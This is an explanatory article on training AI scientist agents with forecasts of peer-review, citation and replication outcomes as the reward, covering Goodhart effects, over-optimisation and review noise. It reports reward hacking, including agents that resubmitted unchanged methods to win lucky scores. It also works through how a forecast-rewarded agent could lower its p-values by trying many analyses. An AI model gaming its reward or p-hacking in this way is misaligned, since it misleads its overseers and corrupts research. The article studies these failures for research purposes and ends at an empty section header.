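# Predicted research outcomes as reward for AI scientist agents

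## Why an AI scientist might be paid by a forecast

An AI scientist agent is a language-model system that carries out research steps itself, from proposing ideas to running experiments and writing papers. Like other language models, it can improve through training on scored attempts. The scores could come from the results scientists care about, but those arrive late. Reviewers take months to decide on a paper, citations build up over years, and a replication, meaning a test of the published claim with new data, may never happen. One way to avoid the wait is to forecast the result and use the forecast as the score.

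The forecast comes from an outcome predictor, which is any model, person or market that estimates a later research outcome from current information. A predicted-outcome reward is computed from that estimate, while an observed-outcome reward is computed from the measured outcome.

### How long research outcomes take

The gap is easy to see in machine learning, where experiments run on computers and an agent can do all the work. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, produces complete machine-learning papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for one paper at anything from several hours to over 15. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, estimated the cost at around $140, according to Scientific American. A graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

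After submitting a paper, authors wait months for a decision. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, took papers until 6 May 2026 and set its decision date for 24 September, 141 days later. ICLR, another main conference, plans 82 days for its next round, from 25 September to 16 December 2026.

Citations are slower. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) gives a mean of 6.24 months before a paper's first citation, and suggests that most computer systems papers take more than five years to reach their citation peak. Among computer science papers with at least ten years of history, *On the categorization of scientific citation profiles in computer sciences* (2015) found that 25.2% peaked within five years and then faded, while 3.7% drew very few citations at first and peaked only after five years or more. A count taken after one year would miss this second group.

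Most papers are never replicated. Replication is hard because, as Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, a paper leaves out much of the research behind it, so whoever repeats the experiment has to work out the missing details.

### Training on a late reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a task *x*, it samples an output *y* with probability π(*y*|*x*). Each attempt is called an episode, and its score is the reward, *r*(*x*, *y*). The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward.

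A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several outputs for the same task and compares their rewards. If three papers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the agent more likely to write papers like the third and less likely to write papers like the first two.

Reinforcement learning requires many rewards. In one run that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, each training step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers each, for a total of 512 scored answers. If the answers were conference papers and the reward were the decision at NeurIPS, each step would take 141 days. A run of 100 steps would then last almost 39 years and send 51,200 papers to volunteer reviewers.

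Submitting all the papers at once would not remove the delay, because each training step changes the policy and the next step needs outputs from the changed policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls data on-policy when the exact current version of the agent generated it. A citation count that arrives five years late describes a paper by a model that its developers have long since replaced. The field will also have changed, and reviewers might no longer be interested in a paper they liked in 2021.

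A bare verdict also carries little information. A paper results from thousands of small decisions, and "reject" does not show which of them went wrong. Falck and colleagues faced this problem when they trained an agent on hour-long research tasks with an automated judge. To keep the training stable, they averaged three judgements per attempt and had the judge divide the credit among the agent's individual turns, neither of which a programme committee does.

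Chatbot developers faced a milder version of the same problem, since they could not ask a person to rate every answer during training. They used a reward model, whose output serves as the reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people rate a sample of answers, a separate model learns to reproduce their ratings, and the policy then trains against that model. An outcome predictor can serve the same purpose. It can learn from the decisions and citation counts of past papers, then score a new paper immediately.

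If the forecast *f*(*y*) equalled the expected value of the eventual outcome *Y* for every output *y* the agent could produce, a policy's average reward would be the same whether it was calculated from forecasts or from outcomes, and both rewards would favour the same policy. This is hard to achieve for every output because the predictor has learned mostly from papers that people wrote, while training pushes the agent towards papers that nobody has written yet.

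### Selecting, measuring and training

A developer can use an outcome predictor without training the agent on its predictions. The simplest way is to have the agent write, say, twenty papers and submit the one the predictor ranks highest. The predictor can also help choose which experiments to run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, propose "research outcome forecasters" that would estimate whether an intervention will work, so that expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas.

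Another use is measuring progress. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and returns review scores, and used it to compare versions of The AI Scientist running on different language models. A flaw in the reviewer would mislead the developers about their progress but would not change the agent.

Using the forecast as the training reward, rather than only to select papers, lets the predictor's errors shape the agent. For example, a predictor might slightly overrate papers with many tables. When used to select from twenty existing papers, it would favour some table-heavy ones, but as a training reward it would lead the agent to include more tables in each new batch, whether or not they are useful. Researchers have already trained models with predicted citations as the reward.

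### Rewards that need no forecast

Some research questions have an answer within the hour, and then a developer can simply measure it. Chen and colleagues set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, among them deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The score on each benchmark was

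(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

the share of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. A model that moves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale ending at 1 has closed half. The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks by their geometric mean, so a method that left even one of them at or below the baseline scored zero.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap, against 20% for human researchers. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figures are the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Agents can also cheat on measured scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of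 those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The agents used the scores to guide their search but were not trained on them.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained a policy to propose ideas for improving the training of language models. An automated system turned each idea into code, ran it and used the result as the reward, with zero for code that failed. On a task where the ideas had to raise a model's accuracy in mathematics, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On another task, which used 1,024 graphics processors per round, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were one of two simple modifications. By the last round, 119 of 128 were. Si and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to favor simple ideas because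 complicated ones crashed more often and so received no reward.

That result did not involve a forecast. Some of the harm that one might blame on a bad predictor can therefore come from rewarding the average attempt, when science often benefits most from the rare excellent one.

Measured rewards need a short experiment and a number that everyone accepts as the goal. Without these, developers can use a rubric, a list of requirements that a grader checks one by one. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a model that writes research plans. A language model extracted a research goal from each published paper, along with a list of things any good plan for that goal must contain. Another model then cut the list to ten items. The machine-learning part of the collection had 6,872 research goals for training, all from papers accepted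 at NeurIPS or ICLR.

The policy, a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, was given only the goal. The grader was a frozen copy of the same model that was also given the rubric. The rubric makes grading easier than planning, so the frozen copy can usefully grade the version being trained. A rubric item counted only if the matching part of the plan also followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or ignored the required format. A plan that satisfies seven of ten items gets a reward of 0.7, or −0.3 if it is 800 words long.

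Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare the model's plans for 100 goals from before and after training. Three experts judged each goal, and the work took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave it an average score of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the plan from before training. The trained model's plans did worse on practical matters, winning only 43.7% of comparisons on how clear they were to execute and 36.4% on feasibility. In the conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, experts also preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

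The training run showed over-optimisation, in which a policy's score from its reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. After about step 120, the grader's scores continued to rise, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept pace. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues kept the checkpoint from step 100.

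A plan can satisfy all ten rubric items and the experiment can still fail, so a rubric reward is not a forecast. In 73.4% of comparisons, the experts judged that the trained model's plan would lead to better results, but nobody carried out the plans.

Falck and colleagues tied the rubric more closely to real results by having their agent reproduce a figure from a published paper and letting the judge inspect and rerun its code. They chose replication partly because earlier judges for AI-written papers imitated peer review, which they say has "minimal ground truth and considerable noise". Their objection applies equally to a predictor of review decisions, because it learns from the same noisy decisions.

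### How to score a forecast

Researchers evaluate outcome predictors with a few accuracy measures. In an imaginary example, a predictor gives each of five papers a probability of acceptance.

| Paper | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | accepted |
| B | 0.6 | rejected |
| C | 0.4 | accepted |
| D | 0.3 | rejected |
| E | 0.1 | rejected |

**AUC** is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. This example has six pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. The predictor ranks all but one correctly (it puts B above C), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

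**Balanced accuracy** is the average of a predictor's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. With a cut-off of 0.5, the predictor correctly classifies one of two accepted papers and two of three rejected ones, so its balanced accuracy is the average of 0.50 and 0.67, or 0.58. Plain accuracy can mislead when most papers fail. On one set of ICLR papers that Lu and colleagues used, rejecting every paper gave 65% accuracy but a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, the same as random guessing.

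The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For the five papers it is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.172. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

**Rank correlation** suits outcomes that are amounts, such as citations. It runs from +1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. If a predictor ranks four papers A, B, C, D and their order by citations is A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order in both lists and one is reversed. Kendall's version is therefore (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's version uses the differences in rank and gives 0.8. Real values can be much lower. On replication attempts that Falck and colleagues picked because two automated judges disagreed about them, Kendall's measure was 0.30 between two human experts and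 0.19 between their rubric judge and the humans.

Some of these measures matter more for training than others. If the predictor halved every forecast in the table, the AUC would stay at 0.83 while the Brier score worsened to 0.223. Training with GRPO would be unaffected, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so good ranking matters more here than calibrated probabilities. But the predictor has to rank attempts at the same task, and an AUC is usually computed over papers on many topics. A predictor can reach a high AUC by recognising fashionable topics and still rank eight papers on one topic no better than chance.

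## What theory says about optimising an imperfect forecast

Suppose a predictor ranks attempts at the same task better than chance, but far from perfectly. A developer who picks papers by its forecasts gets better papers on average, but the chosen papers tend to be worse than forecast. Statisticians call this shortfall the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. A simple model gives the size of both the gain and the shortfall.

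### Choosing the best of *n* papers

An agent writes *n* papers on one task. Each paper has a true quality *Q* and a forecast *F*, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Assume that *Q* and *F* are jointly normal with correlation *r*, so that each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud. Quality then splits into two parts:

*Q* = *rF* + √(1 − *r*²) *Z*

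Here *Z* is a normal variable with mean zero that has nothing to do with the forecast. The developer picks the paper with the highest *F*. Since the choice depends only on the forecasts, *Z* still averages zero for the chosen paper, and its expected quality is

E[*Q*] = *r* × *m*ₙ

where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal variables. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give this proof. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, state the result as a ratio: selection by forecast achieves a fraction *r* of the gain from perfect selection, however many candidates there are.

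The expected maximum has no simple formula, but Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral that a computer can evaluate. For *r* = 0.45, the results in standard deviations are:

| Papers written | Forecast for the chosen paper | Its expected true quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.46 | 1.78 |

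True quality keeps rising, but more and more slowly, because *m*ₙ grows roughly like √(2 ln *n*). Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates exact values, which show how much quality an imperfect forecast loses. A perfect predictor would need only two or three papers to match the 0.69 in the first row, four or five to match the second row, and eight or nine to match the third, where the imperfect predictor needed 1,000.

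Reddy M and Karmakar also derive a rule for very large numbers of candidates: an imperfect predictor needs about *N* to the power 1/*r*² candidates to match a perfect predictor's best of *N*. At *r* = 0.45, the exponent is almost 5. They warn that the rule overstates the number needed at practical sizes. For *N* = 9, it gives about 52,000 candidates, while the exact calculation gives about 1,200.

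The size of the gap depends on the scale of the forecasts. If each forecast were the true quality plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.45 would mean that quality accounted for only a fifth of the variance in forecasts. A formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026) then gives an overestimate of 2.7 standard deviations for ten papers and 5.7 for 1,000. A developer who knows *r* can remove the gap by shrinking every forecast towards the average, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this error as the easiest kind to beat. But shrinking doesn't change the ranking, so the developer still selects the same paper, with a more accurate estimate of its quality.

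Real scorers can deviate far from the formula. Reddy M and Karmakar tested scorers on computer programs, which can be run to see whether they work. One learned scorer had a correlation of about 0.50 with the truth but achieved only 0.32 of a perfect scorer's result when selecting from 4,096 candidates. Language-model judges had a correlation of 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of a perfect scorer's result with 32 candidates. Selection depends only on which programs score highest, and the judges gave good programs the top scores even though their scores matched quality poorly overall.

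### Converting an AUC to a correlation

Tests of predictors often report an AUC instead of a correlation. To convert one to the other, assume that forecasts for successes and forecasts for failures follow two normal curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart. The difference between a random success and a random failure then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so, as *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives,

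AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. An AUC of 0.76, in the range that researchers have measured for forecasts of replication, gives *d* = √2 × 0.706 = 1.00. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, supplies the next step. If a share *s* of cases succeed,

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 1/(*s*(1 − *s*)))

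For a 50/50 outcome, the correlation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. When only 10% of cases succeed, the same AUC corresponds to a correlation of 0.29.

This correlation is with a yes/no outcome, which the best-of-*n* formula does not fit. A 50/50 outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a gain of 1.13 standard deviations would raise the chance of success from 50% to an impossible 106%. The formula makes sense only for a continuous quality, with success meaning that quality exceeds some threshold. Salgado notes that in that case the conversion understates the correlation by a factor of about 1.25 for a 50/50 split. The correlation with quality would then be about 0.56, and the best of 100 papers would be 1.40 standard deviations above average instead of 1.13.

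Both calculations need the correlation among candidates for one task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74, even if the judge's scores track quality well across the whole dataset. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one correct run from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing a correct run with a single flawed one. Some of that drop is expected because a larger group contains more wrong options.

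### Noise in the outcome

So far the target has been true quality, but a predictor learns from outcomes, which also depend on luck. A good paper can get a hostile reviewer, and a replication of a true effect can miss significance by chance. Let λ be the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from quality. A predictor with correlation *r* to quality has a correlation of only *r*√λ to outcomes. Even someone who knew every paper's quality exactly would reach only √λ, which is the highest correlation any predictor could achieve and is called the noise ceiling.

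Outcome noise therefore makes a predictor look worse than it is. If luck accounts for half the variance in outcomes, a measured correlation of 0.45 with outcomes corresponds to a correlation of 0.45/√0.5 ≈ 0.64 with quality.

Luck also weakens the alternative of rewarding observed outcomes. If luck accounted for 80% of the variance in outcomes, the correlation between outcome and quality would be only √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Choosing papers by their outcomes would then work no better than choosing them by a forecast whose correlation with quality was also 0.45. A forecast could even be the better reward, because a predictor trained on thousands of decisions averages out the luck in each one. However, it would still learn biases that reviewers share, such as overrating fashionable topics.

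### Heavy-tailed errors

The best-of-*n* formula also assumes that very large errors are very rare, as they are in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so a single extreme value can be far larger than all the others.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the forecast as true quality plus an independent error and keeps only the candidates whose forecast exceeds a threshold. If the error is light-tailed enough and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the average quality of the remaining candidates without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, their average quality ends up no higher than that of unselected candidates as the threshold rises, a result the paper calls catastrophic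 Goodhart. This happens because one huge error is more likely than a large error combined with high quality, so the highest forecasts come almost entirely from huge errors.

Developers often try to limit such damage with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. This penalty can fail when the distribution of scores has a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. Raising the frequency of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.15. Making scores above a million occur once in 100,000 attempts also adds at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. A policy can therefore have an enormous average reward and almost no penalty while nearly all its outputs stay as they were. The proof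 shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but giving the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of answers would have added over 13 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. A predicted probability of acceptance or replication cannot be heavy-tailed because it never exceeds 1, but a predicted citation count has no upper limit. A developer could cap the count or take its logarithm, but that would also reduce the reward for the rare paper that deserves thousands of citations.

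Even when errors have light tails, selecting for high forecasts can fail if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the forecast is exact for very good and very bad candidates, but has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of average quality. The forecasts are unbiased at every level of quality. About one candidate in 190 is ordinary but has a forecast above 5, while only one in 3.5 million has a true quality above 5, so selecting for the highest forecasts would fill the shortlist with ordinary candidates.

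*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In this model too, the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

### Errors that training makes more common

Unlike selecting papers by the forecast, training on it makes the agent write more of whatever the predictor overrates, such as the surplus tables in the earlier example. The agent then no longer writes papers like those in the first batch, where the correlation was measured.

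The harm from optimising an imperfect forecast depends on which outputs the predictor overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a small model with two faulty scores that each overrate some output by as much as 0.9. The average true reward starts at 0.31. One score overrates outputs that are rare at first. Training on it raises the true reward to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40, while best-of-*n* selection raises it to 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.10. The other score makes its largest error on an output that is already common. With that score, even a restricted form of optimisation leaves the true reward at about 0.04, while the faulty score is 0.87.

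### Goodhart's law and its varieties

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

**Regressional** Goodhart is the winner's curse from the best-of-*n* calculation. Choosing the highest forecast also tends to select a large error, and this happens with any imperfect measure, even an unbiased one.

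**Extremal** Goodhart happens when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure worked. Suppose that, among human papers with two to ten experiments, those with more experiments did better in review. A predictor could extend that trend and predict a good review for a paper with 200 trivial experiments, although no reviewer has seen such a paper.

**Causal** Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters students' marks, which doesn't improve their learning. In research, a link to public code might predict quality because careful groups tend to share their code, but adding such a link would not improve a careless paper.

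**Adversarial** Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. It includes the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. The payment gave people a reason to increase the measure, the number of dead cobras, in a way the authorities had not considered.

### Paying for low p-values

P-values are an example of how these problems could arise in science. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Published findings with lower p-values tend to replicate more often, so a predictor of replication can reasonably use them. An agent rewarded by the forecast then has an incentive to lower its p-values, which it can do in more than one way.

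One way is to collect more data. Suppose a treatment raises an outcome by 0.3 standard deviations. With 50 people in each of two groups, the expected test statistic is 0.3 × √(50/2) = 1.5, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.13. With 200 people per group, it is 3.0, with a p-value of 0.0027. A replication that also had 200 people per group would have about an 85% chance of finding a significant effect in the same direction.

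Another way is to try many analyses and report the best. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and the agent tests different outcomes, subgroups and statistical adjustments, then writes up the analysis with the lowest p-value. With 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 256, the chance that at least one is 0.0027 or lower is 50%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the agent might need more of them, but each may take only seconds of computing. Because the treatment does nothing, a new study would have a 2.5% chance of "replicating" the reported effect.

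If the forecast depends only on the p-value, both papers receive the same reward, although one claim has an 85% chance of replicating and the other 2.5%. The predictor may have been accurate on human papers, whose authors had limited time to try different analyses. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's account of the cobra effect, in which an agent changes a cause that was hidden or constant when someone chose the measure.

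A larger sample is not a complete safeguard either. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations also gives a p-value of about 0.0027 with 20,000 people per group. The effect is real, but a replication with 200 people per group would have only about a 5% chance of finding it. A better predictor would need the sample size, the effect size and a full record of the analyses. That record would have to come from the computer logs, not the agent's own account.

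### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

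With *D* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

*R* = *D*(α − β*D*) for best-of-*n* selection, and

*R* = *D*(α − β log *D*) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward rises at first, then falls once the β term grows faster than the α term. For best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at α²/(4β) when *D* = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the peak reward and the distance the policy can move before the reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from tests with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

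Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage from over-optimisation. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Larger policies did not over-optimise more, but Gao and colleagues cautioned that the curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because true quality always rises with the forecast in the best-of-*n* calculation. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the fall to extremal Goodhart, while Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward models' errors depended on quality. The two explanations are compatible, because unfamiliar answers may be both overrated and bad.

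Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubric rewards. In a test on medical questions, the independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%.

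Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the theory. They proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Letting the policy move much further than log *M* brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log *M* fitted the peak reward well, even after random noise had reversed 33.6% of the labels. The growth is very slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only 40%. A larger archive of past review decisions might therefore extend the useful range of a predicted-outcome reward only slightly.

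Other recent work looks for ways to avoid the fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the true reward from best-of-*n* selection has at most one peak, so a developer with some true scores can find the best *n*. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that choosing at random with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the highest, helped only modestly in robot-control tests. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers, and results then kept improving as *n* grew. For an AI scientist agent, this penalty would also lower the scores of original ideas, because they are unfamiliar too.

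A more direct remedy is to keep retraining the predictor on real outcomes. Reddy M and Karmakar used GRPO to train a policy to write programs. With a fixed reward model, the predicted reward rose while the true reward, measured by running the programs, fell by 90%. When they retrained the reward model during the run, using real results for 10% of the programs, the true reward ended up six times as high as with the fixed model. The experiment was small. Running a program also takes only seconds, while conference decisions or replications would arrive too late to correct the predictor during an ordinary training run.

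## Automated reviewers compared with human decisions

Conference decisions are the most convenient outcome for training a predictor because they arrive within months, and ICLR publishes reviews and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers. The usual predictor is an automated reviewer. A fair test of its accuracy must also consider how often human committees agree with each other.

### The AI Scientist's reviewer

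The Automated Reviewer that Lu and colleagues built for The AI Scientist uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model. It reads a paper and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, then lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and recommends acceptance or rejection. It writes five independent reviews this way. A language model then acts as the area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews at a conference, and combines the five reviews into one decision.

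The test compared these decisions with ICLR's actual decisions on two sets of papers. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini might have seen in training, and the other had papers from 2025, after its training data ended.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
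| Human committee | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would have rejected. The human figures come from a different conference, NeurIPS 2021, where two committees judged the same papers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison inexact.

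On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer matches the human committee in balanced accuracy but has the opposite error rates. It accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, while the committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted. If we assume the two normal curves used earlier to convert an AUC into a correlation, both rows correspond to an AUC of about 0.74. The reviewer and the committee would then be equally good at distinguishing accepted from rejected papers, but the reviewer would have a lower bar for acceptance.

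When most papers are bad, a lenient reviewer can pass many more bad papers than good ones. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers and 50 of them deserve acceptance. With the 2025 error rates, the reviewer passes 83% of the good papers, or about 42, and 52% of the other 950, or 494. Only about 8% of the papers it passes deserve acceptance, compared with 5% of all the papers. With the human committee's error rates, the figure would be 13%. Both calculations assume that error rates are the same for an agent's papers as for human ones.

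Lu and colleagues also tested The AI Scientist with human reviewers by submitting three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the researchers then withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three average submissions would have had a 22% chance of at most one acceptance. The researchers had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and they judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

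### The noise ceiling of peer review

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement. In both years, a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

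The human error rates compared with the Automated Reviewer's follow from the 2021 counts. One committee accepted 206 papers, and the other rejected 107 of those (52%). The first committee rejected 558 papers, excluding withdrawn ones, and the other accepted 96 of those (17%).

This disagreement limits how accurately anyone can predict a decision. Suppose a randomly chosen committee would accept a paper with probability *p*. Two such committees disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster who knew *p* would guess the more likely decision and be wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. If disagreement averages 23%, even this forecaster would be wrong at least 13% of the time, so accuracy cannot exceed 87%. For comparison, rejecting every paper would have been right 77% of the time.

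The average final scores of the two 2021 committees had a correlation of 0.586. If this correlation comes entirely from the papers' true quality and the remaining variation in scores is luck, a predictor that knew each paper's quality would have a correlation of √0.586, or 0.77, with one committee's scores. Assuming normal distributions and a committee that accepts its top 22.7% of papers, the average rate for the two committees, the same predictor would have an AUC of about 0.88 for that committee's decisions. This is a noise ceiling for predictors that read only the paper. A predictor that also sees the committee's scores can do better because those scores reflect some of the luck that affects the decision.

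Agreement was worst for the most selective choices. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special recognition and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. An agent that aims for exceptional papers would therefore learn from the noisiest part of the data.

Some evidence suggests that reviews at NeurIPS and ICLR are similarly noisy. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated noise from ICLR's reviews between 2017 and 2025. Its simulation of two committees with three reviews per paper matched the 23% disagreement between committees at NeurIPS 2021.

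Reviews may have become noisier since then. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027 that had three reviews each. One reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two. If all reviewers are equally reliable, the average of three ratings would correlate at about 0.35 with the average from three new reviewers. For initial scores at NeurIPS 2021, the correlation was 0.575. Part of the difference may come from ICLR's new four-point scale, which creates many ties.

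Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference in 2014, investigated the cause of that year's disagreement in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split each review score into three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). Once scores were adjusted for leniency, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

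Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. The narrow range of scores among accepted papers by itself lowers the correlation, but the result still suggests that a reward based on predicted review scores would give little guidance about later influence once papers are good enough to be accepted.

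Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

### Newer models against real decisions

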